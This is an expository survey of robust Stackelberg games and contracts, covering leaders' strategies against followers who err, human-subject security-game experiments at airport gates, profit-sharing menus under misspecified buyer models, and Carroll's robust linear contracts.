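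The problem can be easier in games with more structure. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) covers games in which a defender assigns limited resources to possible targets. The Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard have used systems based on such games. A defender can rarely know exactly how much an attacker values each target. She could assign probabilities to his possible payoffs, but algorithms for the resulting games are often too slow for large problems. If she instead specifies a range for each payoff, she can use the paper's methods to compute a robust strategy in polynomial time.

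*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2018) extends the idea to games with a sequence of moves. It puts an interval around the follower's payoff at each possible end of the game, and the leader prepares for any action that would be optimal for some payoffs within these intervals. It also covers a follower who looks only a few moves ahead, using the intervals to describe how he evaluates the positions he can see. Both versions require solving a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) of the same order of size as the program for known payoffs.

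Kroer and colleagues still assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the original problem returns at the edge of the interval. In the inspection game with gains between 0.7 and 1.3, the optimal probability of 0.245 leaves a follower who gains 1.3 exactly indifferent. If he makes a small mistake, or his true gain is 1.31, he may cheat. The leader can combine the two approaches by using intervals for the payoffs and adding a margin for the follower's mistakes.

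### Computing the robust strategy

The standard equilibrium is easy to compute. For each of the follower's actions, the leader solves one linear program to find her best strategy among those that make that action optimal for the follower. She then picks the best of these strategies. With a margin, she has to decide which set of the follower's actions to leave near-optimal. If the follower has n actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible nonempty sets.

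Gan and colleagues prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, approximating the best secured payoff to within 1/(2n) is NP-hard in general. They show that solving the leader's problem would also solve a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether k triples from a given collection can cover 3k items exactly once each.

In the constructed game, each of the leader's actions stands for a triple. The follower has one harmful action for each item, which stays near-optimal unless the leader's total probability on triples containing that item reaches almost 1/k. He also has an action for each triple, which becomes near-optimal once she plays that triple with more than a tiny probability, and which then gives her a payoff equal to only that probability. To guarantee a payoff of 1/k, she must therefore play each triple either almost never or with a probability of about 1/k. Her choice of probabilities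 thus becomes a yes-or-no choice for each triple, as in the puzzle.

The hard cases are games with a small gap in which the leader wants a large margin. If the gap Δ is larger than the margin δ, the mixture from the proof of the bound comes within δ/Δ of the best secured payoff, and the leader can compute this mixture with n + 1 linear programs.

For other cases, Gan and colleagues give a quasi-polynomial scheme, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. It searches a grid of the leader's strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k is about ln(2n)/(2ε²) and ε is the accuracy she wants. For every strategy, some grid point gives her nearly the same payoffs against each of the follower's actions. But moving to that point could change which actions are near-optimal for him, so the scheme also searches the region around each point with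 linear programs. The running time grows roughly as mᵏ, where m is the number of her actions.

This is mainly of theoretical interest for small games. With ten follower actions and ε = 0.1, k is 150. The exact method goes through the possible sets and needs about 28,000 linear programs. Gan and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial scheme exists for any fixed accuracy.

### Several followers who are nearly in equilibrium

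With several followers, the leader may also misjudge which of their equilibria they will play. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu show how much she can lose as a result, using an example with two followers who each choose A or B. The followers earn nothing unless they make the same choice, and the leader loses an amount equal to their total earnings. Under her first option, each follower earns 2 if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. Under her second option, each earns 1 if both choose A and 100 if both choose B.

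If the leader hopes that the followers will choose A, she picks the second option and expects to lose 2. But both followers prefer B, so she is likely to lose 200. A pessimistic leader, who plans for the worst equilibrium, picks the first option and loses at most 6.

Li and colleagues also allow the followers to be slightly suboptimal. In an ε-equilibrium, no follower can gain more than ε by changing only his own action. The leader maximises her payoff in the worst ε-equilibrium, and Li and colleagues then let ε go to zero. They prefer this to planning only for exact equilibria, which may not exist and may change abruptly when the leader changes her action slightly.

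The two approaches can give different answers however small ε is. In another of their examples, two followers choose non-negative numbers a₁ and a₂, and each earns

p = a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)).

The leader chooses a non-negative number a₀ and receives 4a₀ − a₀² − 2a₀p, where p is 0 when both followers choose zero and close to 1 when both choose very large numbers. The followers' only exact equilibrium is for both to choose zero. If one chooses a positive number, the other can always gain by going higher, so the other has no best response. A leader who considers only the exact equilibrium chooses a₀ = 2 and expects 4. But when both followers choose very large numbers, each earns almost 1 and could gain only a little more by going higher. This is an ε-equilibrium, and it leaves the leader with about zero. By choosing a₀ = 1, she guarantees herself at least 1.

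With a single follower and a positive inducibility gap, a tiny δ barely lowers what the leader can secure. Here, allowing for tiny mistakes lowers it from 4 to 1. The example depends on the followers having no largest action, but it shows that with several followers, the leader's loss from allowing for mistakes need not disappear as the mistakes become small.

For games in continuous time, Li and colleagues turn the leader's problem into a contest with an imaginary opponent, who chooses the followers' actions to hurt the leader but incurs a penalty that grows with how far those actions are from an equilibrium. As the penalty increases, the value of the contest rises to the payoff the leader can guarantee against approximate equilibria. They prove this for bounded, uniformly continuous payoffs and dynamics, provided the followers have an ε-equilibrium for every leader action and every positive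 ε. Their method for computing the value in the general game is still heuristic, because the equations they derive do not meet the technical conditions of their theorems.

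## Followers who make mistakes: models and experiments with people

A margin protects the leader against every mistake up to a certain size, but not against larger ones. People often make small mistakes and occasionally make large ones, so the leader may prefer to estimate how likely each mistake is and choose the announcement with the best average result. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* treats planning for the worst case and optimizing the average as the two main ways to handle a suboptimal follower, and notes that the first requires much less prior knowledge about the follower. To estimate probabilities, the leader needs data on how people actually choose. Researchers on security games have collected such data by paying volunteers to play the attacker.

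### Quantal response

In a quantal response model, the follower may choose any action, but he chooses better ones more often. If the leader plays the mixed strategy x, he picks action j with probability

q_j(x) = exp(λπ_F(x, j)) / Σ_k exp(λπ_F(x, k)),

where π_F(x, j) is his expected payoff from action j and λ measures his precision. At λ = 0 he ignores payoffs and picks every action equally often. As λ goes to infinity, his choice approaches the best response, although he still splits evenly between actions that are exactly tied.

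The odds between any two actions depend only on λ times the difference in payoff. With λ = 5, an action that is better by 0.1 is about 1.6 times as likely as the other, and one that is better by 1 is about 148 times as likely.

The value of λ depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If all the follower's payoffs were ten times as large, a λ of 0.5 would describe the same behaviour that a λ of 5 describes with the original payoffs. A leader who uses an estimate from another game therefore has to check that both games measure payoffs on the same scale.

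### Choosing the inspection rate

In the inspection game, complying earns the follower 0 and cheating earns him 1 − 5x, where x is the probability of inspection. The leader's expected payoff against a quantal follower is

(1 − x/2) / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 5x))).

The numerator is what she gets if he complies, and the rest of the expression is the probability that he does.

Suppose λ = 5. At an inspection rate of 0.20 he is indifferent, so he complies half the time and she gets 0.45. At a rate of 0.22, she got 0.89 against a follower who never gives up 0.1 or more, but now she gets only about 0.55 because he cheats 38 per cent of the time. Her best rate is near 0.35, where he cheats about 2 per cent of the time and she gets about 0.81. Inspecting more often would reduce her payoff by more than the extra compliance would add.

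At a rate of 0.35, cheating leaves the follower 0.75 worse off, so a leader who used a margin of 0.75 would inspect equally often. She has to judge how large a loss he might overlook to choose the margin, while using quantal response requires her to estimate λ and trust that the formula describes the pattern of his mistakes. A large enough margin also gives her a guarantee, whereas the quantal model gives her only an average because it assigns every action some probability.

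With more actions, she chooses x to maximise her expected payoff over all the follower's possible choices. This is hard because the exponentials can create several local maxima. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) search uphill from many random starting points and keep the best result, which may not be the global maximum.

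### When lambda is wrong

The table shows what the leader gets in the inspection game if she picks the best rate for one value of λ and the follower has another.

| Inspection rate | Best if she assumes | Payoff if λ = 2 | Payoff if λ = 5 | Payoff if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | a perfect optimiser | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.29 | λ = 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.35 | λ = 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
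| 0.47 | λ = 2 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The leader loses far more by assuming that the follower never errs than by misjudging how often he errs. That assumption leads her to inspect at a rate of 0.20, which gives her a payoff of 0.45 however precise he is, because he has no reason to prefer complying. Among the other rates, overestimating his precision tends to lower her payoff slightly more than underestimating it, since an act of cheating takes away almost all of her payoff and an extra inspection takes away little.

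The result also depends on how she lists his actions. Suppose that he can cheat in two equally profitable ways and she counts them separately. At a rate of 0.20, his predicted probability of complying is then only one third, although nothing about him has changed. At 0.35, counting them separately lowers her expected payoff only from 0.81 to 0.79, so a rate well away from the tie also protects her against this kind of error in the model.

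### Careless choices and accidental slips

In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) model a follower whose choice from a continuous range has a probability density proportional to exp(−λ × cost). In the payment example with a = 0 and u = 2(v − 1), the follower's cost is (v − 1)² plus a constant, so his work v is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1/(2λ).

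If the leader adds the curved penalty R(v − 1)², the variance falls to 1/(2λ(1 + R)), which for R = 9 is a tenth of what it was. The follower's average loss from imprecision stays at 1/(2λ), because his errors shrink just enough to offset the heavier penalty. For a follower whose work varies by a fixed amount whatever the stakes, R = 9 instead multiplied that loss by ten.

Before making her rule steeper, the leader should find out why the follower makes mistakes. A follower who chooses carelessly may take more care when the penalty for errors is heavier. But if a machine operator's errors come from an imprecise tool, he can't prevent them by taking more care, and a heavier penalty mostly hurts him.

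Chen and colleagues have the leader minimise her expected cost, which requires knowing both λ and the follower's cost function. They treat λ as known and have her learn the cost function through repeated play, but they test this in simulations, not on people. Because λ and the cost enter the formula only as a product, she could not tell from the follower's choices alone whether his costs are twice as large or he is twice as precise.

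### Misjudged risks

A quantal follower makes mistakes when comparing his expected payoffs, but the model assumes that those payoffs are correct. People may also misjudge the risks. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes people who overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

With the standard parameter values that Yang and colleagues use, a person values a gain of C at C^0.88 and a loss of C at −2.25C^0.88. He replaces a probability p with the weight

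p^0.64 / (p^0.64 + (1 − p)^0.64)^(1/0.64).

The denominator is the same for x and 1 − x, so in the inspection game, where a cheat stands to gain 1 or lose 4, he is indifferent when

((1 − x)/x)^0.64 = 2.25 × 4^0.88.

This gives x ≈ 0.04. A leader who believes the theory would inspect only slightly more than 4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a follower who maximises his expected payoff. If the follower does maximise his expected payoff, cheating is worth about 0.8 to him at the lower rate, so he cheats and the leader gets nothing. The indifference point is about 0.06 with the parameters that Yang and colleagues fitted to their own participants' choices.

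The follower may also misperceive the leader's strategy. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses psychological evidence that people with little information start by treating all possibilities as equally likely and then adjust too slowly. In its model, the follower perceives a weighted average of equal probabilities, with weight α, and the leader's true probabilities, with weight 1 − α.

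In the inspection game, equal probabilities would mean an inspection rate of 0.5. If α = 0.2, a follower perceives a true rate of 0.125 as 0.20, so the leader can deter him with fewer inspections. At α = 0.4 or above, she need not inspect at all. But if he has watched her closely and α is really 0, cheating is worth 0.375 to him when the inspection rate is 0.125, so a rate chosen to exploit his misperception would not deter him.

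Even a correct description of the follower's attitude to risk may become outdated. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Stackelberg Risk Preference Design*, review evidence that an earthquake made people more tolerant of risk, that economic crises and violent conflict shift risk preferences abruptly, and that people tend to become more cautious as they age. In their model, the leader can pay to change the distribution of risk preferences in a population.

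### Attackers and eight gates

The main experiments on human followers use the same game, which represents the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport as eight gates. The leader chooses the probability that each gate has a guard. There are three guards, so the probabilities add up to 3. The participant sees the reward and the penalty at each gate and chooses one gate to attack. He receives the reward if the gate has no guard and the penalty if it has one. The leader has her own payoff for each outcome.

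The standard strategy in these experiments is the one that works best for the leader against an attacker who never errs and breaks ties in her favour. Since 2007, the airport had scheduled security with software that computes this strategy. Another benchmark is the maximin strategy, which makes the leader's result at her worst gate as good as possible.

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA, a method that combines a margin for suboptimal choices with the correction for anchoring on equal probabilities. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students played 14 games each, and 40 of them faced each combination of strategy, payoffs and information. Before attacking, they saw either the guard placements from 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds or the exact probabilities. Each student started with 8 dollars and gained or lost 15 cents per point.

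COBRA's advantage was largest under the payoffs where an attacker's mistakes could hurt the leader most. When participants knew the exact probabilities, the standard strategy earned the leader −2.19 per game and one version of COBRA earned −0.33. (Most averages are negative because three guards cannot cover eight gates.) Only 12.5 per cent of participants facing the standard strategy chose a gate that gave the leader at least the payoff predicted for that strategy. Against the better version of COBRA, the predicted payoff was lower, and 95 per cent chose a gate that met it.

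With a third set of payoffs, where mistakes hurt the leader less, the standard strategy did significantly better than every other strategy when participants had full information. Pita and colleagues then tested a different α on 40 new participants, and the leader earned −1.35, compared with −1.5 under the standard strategy. The difference is small and comes from two separate groups of people, and Pita and colleagues chose the new α after seeing the first results.

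The fourth set of payoffs was zero-sum, so the attacker's mistakes could only help the leader, and she needed no margin to guard against them. COBRA could therefore improve on the standard strategy only by correcting for anchoring, and it did so significantly when participants had seen five rounds.

The correction for anchoring helped most when participants had seen nothing of the leader's strategy. Because these participants could not react to the strategy, Pita and colleagues could use the same choices to calculate how every value of α would have performed. With the second set of payoffs, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the leader's average from −1.46 to 0.7. When participants knew the exact probabilities, α = 0 should in theory have worked best, but intermediate values did better in three of the four sets. Pita and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to evaluate a strategy that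 spreads the guards very evenly. If so, α measures something other than anchoring when participants know the probabilities, and a leader would have to tune it by trial and error.

### Testing quantal response

Yang and colleagues compared ten strategies on seven sets of payoffs. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them the exact guard probabilities. The researchers first estimated λ = 0.55 from 80 people who each played 35 games; data from the COBRA experiments had given 0.76. Then new participants, 80 to 91 per game by the paper's count, played against the leader's best response to each value and against the other strategies. Each received 50 cents plus a cent per point and learned the results only at the end.

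The table gives the leader's average payoff in three of the seven sets. The values follow from the rounded guard probabilities and choice frequencies that Yang and colleagues report, so the second decimal is approximate.

| Leader's strategy | Payoff set 1.1 | Payoff set 1.3 | Payoff set 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.59 | −0.67 | −0.97 |
| Maximin | −0.55 | −1.18 | −1.36 |
| COBRA | −0.38 | 0.05 | −1.11 |
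| Prospect theory, standard parameters | −0.76 | −0.83 | −0.98 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.68 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.68 |

The quantal strategies did significantly better than maximin in all seven sets, better than the standard strategy in every set except 1.6, and better than COBRA in five sets. The choice percentages for set 1.6 are all multiples of one sixtieth, so probably only 60 people played it, which would have made a real difference harder to detect.

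Set 1.1 shows how the standard strategy failed by relying on the attacker to break a near-tie in the leader's favour. The strategy made each of the eight gates worth between 1.6 and 1.7 to him, but their value to her ranged from −4.0 at gate 8 to 2.7 at gate 6. She expected him to attack gate 6, but only 23 per cent of participants did so, while 36 per cent attacked gate 8.

COBRA avoided the worst of this, but its sharp cutoff caused problems. In set 1.2, one gate offered the attacker a reward of only 1, so COBRA ruled it out as too poor a choice and left it unguarded. About 14 per cent of participants attacked it anyway, and the leader lost 6 each time. Quantal response has no such cutoff and kept some protection at that gate.

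Quantal response predicted the overall distribution of choices better than the standard model, but it was no better at predicting individual choices. By one measure, the distance between predicted and actual choice frequencies was 0.22 to 0.23 for the quantal models and 0.76 for the standard model. Under both kinds of model, the most likely target is the gate with the highest expected payoff, yet about two thirds of participants chose another one. Better predictions of the frequencies help a leader who faces many attackers, but she still cannot tell what a particular attacker will do.

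### The pull of a gate with few guards

When eight gates are exactly tied, quantal response predicts that each attracts one eighth of the attackers, whatever λ is. In set 1.1, gate 8 attracted almost three times that share. It had a guard only 7 per cent of the time, so people seem to have accepted a small reward because they were almost sure to get it.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for the gate with the fewest guards. The bonus they fitted makes an attack on that gate about 2.2 times as likely relative to the others. They tested it with 80 people on four new sets of payoffs, which they chose because the strategies with and without the bonus differed strongly. In the two sets where an attack on the least protected gate would cause the leader a large loss, the strategy with the bonus did significantly better. In the other two, the bonus made little difference.

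In one of the first two sets, participants' choices imply an average payoff of about 1.66 for the leader with the bonus, compared with 1.34 and 0.95 without it. The strategy computed for λ = 0.76 guarded one gate only 5 per cent of the time. By the quantal formula, attacks on this gate should have been about 3 per cent as common as attacks on the most popular gate, but they were 29 per cent as common.

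Another variant, subjective utility quantal response, goes further and drops expected payoffs. The follower scores each gate by a weighted sum,

w₁ × probability of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and these scores replace λπ_F in the formula. The leader estimates the three weights from choices. The sum can represent a strong dislike of guards without a special bonus, and it may be closer to how someone compares gates at a glance. However, it can mislead her in situations unlike those that produced the data. If a gate always has a guard, for instance, nobody can collect its reward, but the weighted sum still makes the gate more attractive when the reward rises.

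### A robust rule without a model of mistakes

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, object that attackers leave too little reliable data to estimate λ. Their method, MATCH, ensures that if the follower takes any action other than his best one, the leader loses at most β times what the follower loses. A very large β gives the standard strategy, and β = 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin.

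In the inspection game, cheating lowers the follower's payoff by 5x − 1 and the leader's by 1 − x/2. With β = 1, she raises x until these losses are equal, at x ≈ 0.36. She gets 0.82 if he complies and, on average, about 0.80 against a quantal follower with λ = 5, which is almost the best she could do if she knew λ. This is partly luck, because the x that β = 1 produces depends on the payoff units. If she measured the follower's payoffs in units half as large, his losses would look twice as big, and β = 1 would give x ≈ 0.29.

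In the experiments, 363 people from Mechanical Turk played 8,823 games in 104 settings. The researchers kept β = 1 throughout and compared MATCH with the leader's best response to a quantal attacker with a λ of about 0.75. They report that MATCH did as well as or better than this alternative in over 90 per cent of settings. If the games were spread evenly over settings and the two strategies, each strategy had about 42 plays per setting, too few to detect a modest difference. The result is good evidence that an untuned robust rule can perform as well as a fitted model, and weaker evidence that it performs better.

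### How much depends on parameters, people and payoffs

One estimate of λ came from students and the other from online workers, and the two lead to almost the same payoffs in the table for the seven-set experiment. The choice between them mattered more in the set with the poorly protected gate, where λ = 0.55 earned 1.34 and λ = 0.76 earned 0.95. COBRA was more sensitive to its parameters. Pita and colleagues set its margin to 2.5 points partly so that its strategy would differ from both the standard one and maximin, and the best α varied with the payoffs and the information.

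Yang and colleagues concede that students and online workers are not much like people who plan attacks on airports, and that a real attacker would not see his options laid out on a screen. They argue that their models rest on features of human choice that many behavioural studies support, and that a defender can adjust the parameters once she knows more about her opponents. The first argument supports the general pattern, that people choose worse options less often, better than it supports any particular value of λ.

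The selection of participants may matter too. The MATCH experiments included two easy games in which one gate had the highest reward and the lowest penalty and was guarded only 5 per cent of the time. The researchers discarded everyone who did not choose that gate. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove careless followers, whom a robust strategy should handle.

Each research team also criticised its predecessor's choice of payoffs. Yang and colleagues sorted 1,000 random payoff sets into four clusters and found that the three sets they had taken from the COBRA experiments all fell in one cluster. They then chose sets from all four clusters, but only ones for which the competing strategies differed clearly, so their results may overstate the difference in a typical game. Pita and colleagues argued in the MATCH paper that even ten settings give a distorted view. They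 generated 1,000 new sets in which the two sides' payoffs were uncorrelated or opposed, and picked 100 that ranged from nearly identical strategies to very different ones.

The standard strategy did badly with both students and online workers, and across several kinds of payoffs, whenever the attacker had an option that was nearly as good as their best one but much worse for the leader. Maximin avoided these large losses and usually gave the leader the narrowest range of results, but it placed guards at gates that few people would have attacked. The ranking of the methods between these two is less certain because it changed with the payoffs and sometimes with the value of a single parameter.

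Yang and colleagues suggest that a defender without data could start with conservative parameters, "somewhat close to settings that result in a standard equilibrium", and then adapt. This would be a poor start in the inspection game. A leader who assumes λ = 100 inspects at a rate of about 0.21 and gets only 0.52 if the follower's λ is actually 5. If she assumes λ = 2, she gets at least 0.72 for any λ of 2 or more.

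## Contracts and prices when the principal's model is wrong

In most economic models the follower can refuse to take part, so the leader has to meet his participation constraint. If he chooses from a menu, such as several versions of a product at different prices, she also has to make the item she intends for him at least as good for him as every other item. Economists call such a requirement binding when it leaves him indifferent. Many of these requirements bind in the menu that is best under her nominal model, so even a small error about the follower can change what he chooses, as with the follower who left in the payment example.

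### A menu with two items

Suppose a seller offers a basic and a premium version of a product, and neither costs anything to make. In her model, half the buyers are casual and would pay up to 10 for either version. The other half are keen and would pay up to 12 for the basic version and 20 for the premium one. She charges 10 for the basic version. A keen buyer would gain 2 by buying it, so she can charge him at most 18 for the premium version, which also leaves him a gain of 2. If buyers break ties in her favour, she earns 14 per buyer on average, the most possible under her model.

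Suppose casual buyers actually value the basic version at 9.90, and keen buyers value the premium version at 19.90. Casual buyers leave, keen buyers switch to the basic version, and her average profit falls to 5. If both errors were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the buyers would make the same choices and her average profit would still be 5.

| Pricing | Basic price | Premium price | Casual buyers choose | Keen buyers choose | Average profit |
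|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prices in her model | 10.00 | 18.00 | Nothing | Basic | 5.00 |
| 0.50 off both prices | 9.50 | 17.50 | Basic | Basic | 9.50 |
| 3 per cent off both prices | 9.70 | 17.46 | Basic | Premium | 13.58 |
| 10 per cent off both prices | 9.00 | 16.20 | Basic | Premium | 12.60 |
| Best prices for the actual buyers | 9.90 | 17.80 | Basic | Premium | 13.85 |

Taking the same amount off both prices brings the casual buyers back, but it doesn't make the premium version more attractive compared with the basic one. A percentage discount does make it more attractive, because it takes more off the version that earns the seller more.

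When an indifferent buyer switches away from his intended item, the seller loses little if the new item is almost as profitable. With hundreds of versions at closely spaced prices, for example, a keen buyer might choose the next version down. The seller can still lose a lot when the buyer is indifferent between items that earn very different amounts. A non-local incentive constraint requires the buyer to like his intended item at least as much as such a distant alternative. These constraints commonly bind, leaving the buyer indifferent, when buyers differ in more than one respect.

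### Sharing the profit with the buyer

Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, show that when non-local constraints may bind, even a slight error in the seller's model of buyers' preferences can cause a large loss that does not vanish as the model improves. They propose that the seller first compute the best menu for her model, then give the buyer a fixed proportion of the profit she would have made on whichever item he buys. If production is free, as in the example, this is a percentage discount on the price. Otherwise, she discounts only her margin over cost.

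An earlier version of the paper, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), gives an explicit bound on the loss. The seller's model contains a finite number of typical buyers, each weighted by the share of actual buyers it represents. Let e be the largest possible difference between an actual buyer's valuation of any item and that of the typical buyer who represents him. With money scaled so that the largest possible profit on a sale is 1, let τ be the proportion of profit that the seller gives away.

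Suppose the typical buyer would choose item A at the original prices, but the actual buyer chooses item B at the discounted ones. The typical buyer liked A at least as much as B. The actual buyer's valuations differ from his by at most e for each item, so at the original prices B could have been better for the actual buyer by at most 2e. If the discount had favoured A by more than 2e, he would not have chosen B. Therefore

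τ × (profit on A − profit on B) ≤ 2e,

where both profits are at the original prices. The switch costs the seller at most 2e/τ, and the discount costs her at most τ. A larger discount limits the damage from switching but gives away more on every sale. The sum of the two costs is smallest at τ = √(2e), where it equals 2√(2e).

This compares her actual profit with what her model predicts. The prediction may itself be below what she could earn if she knew the truth, but a second application of the same argument shows that this shortfall is also at most 2√(2e). So her total loss is at most

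4√(2e).

In the two-item example, the largest possible profit is 20 and the errors are 0.1, so e = 0.005 and the formula gives a discount of 10 per cent. The bound on the loss is 8, but the actual loss in the table is 1.25. A discount of 3 per cent works better, but to choose it the seller would need to know more about which ties might break.

The bound falls slowly as the model improves. With an error of 2 per cent of the largest profit, the discount is 20 per cent and the bound is 80 per cent of that profit. With an error of 0.02 per cent, these figures are 2 and 8 per cent. If the error is above about 3 per cent, the bound exceeds the largest profit and so guarantees nothing. The seller needs a reliable upper limit on the size of her error but does not need to know its direction. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her error exceeds the limit, Madarász and Prat would have her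 add 5 percentage points to the bound, as if she earned nothing in that case.

They also prove that if she starts from her model's best menu and changes only the prices, she needs some form of profit sharing. Their proof uses a seller with one generic product and many personalised ones. Suppose everyone values the generic product at 10. Half the buyers want nothing better, and the rest value a version made exactly for them at amounts spread evenly between 10 and 18. The seller could earn an average of 12 per buyer by charging each his full valuation. But her model contains only some of these buyers, so she offers only their versions. A buyer whose ideal version lies between two that she offers might value the nearest one at 13.60 when it costs 14, so he buys the generic product instead. However many versions she adds, almost every buyer who wants a personalised product is still in this position,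 and her average profit stays at 10.

Profit sharing discounts the personalised versions more than the generic product, and most buyers who had switched to the generic product return to the personalised versions once those versions are close enough together. Madarász and Prat accept that other methods may do better on narrower problems, especially those where buyers differ in only one respect.

### When the leader knows only some of the follower's options

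The seller in these examples knows what buyers can choose because she wrote the menu, but an employer may not know all the ways a worker could do the job. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a leader who knows only some of the follower's possible actions. She sees only his output y, pays him w(y) ≥ 0, and keeps the rest. Each action has a nonnegative cost to the follower and a probability distribution over output. She judges each contract by its lowest expected profit across all the sets of unknown actions he might have.

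A linear contract pays the follower a fixed share α of output. Suppose he has a known action that would give him an expected payoff of V under this contract. Extra options cannot make him worse off, so he ends up with at least V, and his pay must be at least V too. For every unit she pays him, she keeps (1 − α)/α, so her expected profit is at least

V(1 − α)/α.

In Carroll's illustration, the follower receives one third of output and has a known action worth 400 to him. The leader keeps twice as much as she pays him, so she is guaranteed at least 800.

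To see how she would choose the share α, suppose the known action costs the follower 25 and produces 100 on average. His average payoff from it is 100α − 25.

| Follower's share | Her profit if he takes the known action | Her guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

A share of 0.25 just covers the agent's cost. That is the best share for the principal if he has no other action available, but it leaves him willing to do nothing. At 0.50, he earns 25 from the known action, so he would switch to an unknown free action only if it produced at least 50, which would leave the principal with at least 25. She gives up 25 in the case she expects in order to raise her guarantee from 0 to 25.

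In general, for a known action with expected output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)². If the principal knows several actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest √E − √c, which need not be the one that creates the largest surplus. A second action with expected output 144 and cost 64 would create a surplus of 80, compared with 75 for the first, but its guarantee would be only 16.

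Under the principal's nominal model, a bonus for reaching a target can look as good as a share of output, yet guarantee her nothing. Suppose the agent's known action produces either 200 or 0 with equal probability, and she offers a bonus of 100 for any output of at least 100. His expected pay is 50, the same as under a half share. But he may also have a free action that produces exactly 100 slightly more than a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. After effort costs, he is better off with this action than with the known one, and when it succeeds, she pays him the entire output.

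Carroll proves that no deterministic contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. The proof starts from any contract and plots it as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical one. Each action's expected output and expected pay give a point in the smallest convex region that contains the curve. The follower takes only actions that pay him at least V, so the leader's worst case lies on the left edge of this region, at height V. The new contract is the straight line that touches the region at that point.

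The line is never below the old curve, so the follower's known actions are worth at least as much to him as before. Every action now gives a point on the line, where his expected pay and the principal's expected profit rise together, so she does at least as well as in her old worst case. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it without changing his incentives.

The best contract remains linear if the follower can refuse to take part. Suppose he insists on an expected payoff of 35. The leader could keep his share at one half and add a fixed payment of 10, which would lower her guarantee from 25 to 15. Raising his share to 0.60 instead would give him the same payoff from the known action and lower her guarantee only to 23.3.

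The leader can do better still by choosing the contract at random. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows this for every case in which the best linear contract pays the follower a positive share. In the example, suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between shares of 0.40 and 0.60, and the follower sees the result before he acts. If his possible actions do not depend on the coin, her guaranteed average profit rises from 25 to about 29. The free action that hurts her most at 0.60 produces about 58. He would also take it at 0.40, where it leaves her 35 instead of the 22.5 that a fixed share of 0.40 guarantees. Randomizing helps only a leader who judges a random contract by its average profit.

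### Guarantees that depend on what the leader rules out

A linear contract is best against a wide range of unknown actions, but a leader who can rule some of them out may do better with another contract. Carroll notes that the best contract is generally not linear when the leader knows all the follower's actions. With two actions and finitely many output levels, for example, she would pay only for the output that most strongly indicates the costlier action.

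Carroll's result requires only that the follower might have one unknown action, but that action must be allowed to differ greatly from the known ones. In the example with the half share, the leader's worst case is a free action that produces about half as much as the known one. If she is sure that the follower has no such action, the contract protects her against something that cannot happen, and Carroll's argument no longer shows that it is the best one. If the follower could gain a lot from harmful actions, such as stealing the output, the leader may be unable to guarantee herself any profit.

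How the principal measures the worst case also matters. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) compares several such measures in pricing problems. In one case, every price rule designed for a single criterion had a relative performance below 85 per cent when judged by all the criteria, while a rule designed for all of them reached 98 per cent. This rule was not drastically different from the others, so a seller may be able to avoid depending on one criterion without giving up much. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) warns that, in robust optimisation generally, a plan made for the worst case may perform poorly when the worst case does not occur, and its guarantee is useless if the worst case is bad enough.

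A leader can check how sensitive her guarantee is by considering cases just outside those she planned for. Suppose a seller is certain that a buyer values her product at between 10 and 20. Charging 10 maximizes her worst-case profit, because it guarantees a sale and a profit of 10. But if the buyer values the product at 9.99, he won't buy it, and this slight error in her assumption eliminates the entire guaranteed profit.

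The half-share contract passes this check for several kinds of error. If the known action costs the follower 26 instead of 25, his payoff from it and her guaranteed profit each fall by 1. Her guarantee also falls by 1 if unknown actions may carry a private benefit of up to 1, or if he may settle for an action that is 1 worse than his best. For a share α, each unit of such error reduces her guaranteed profit by (1 − α)/α units. This is a good reason to use the contract even if she does not believe in the exact set of possibilities from which Carroll derived it.

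### Contracts for a follower who is only nearly optimal

A leader who knows all the follower's actions may still be unsure that he will pick the one that is best for him. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who plans for the action that is worst for her among those within δ of his best, as in a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower's action produces a random outcome, and the leader can base her payments only on that outcome. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, payments cannot be negative, and the follower can always do nothing, at no cost to him and with no reward to her.

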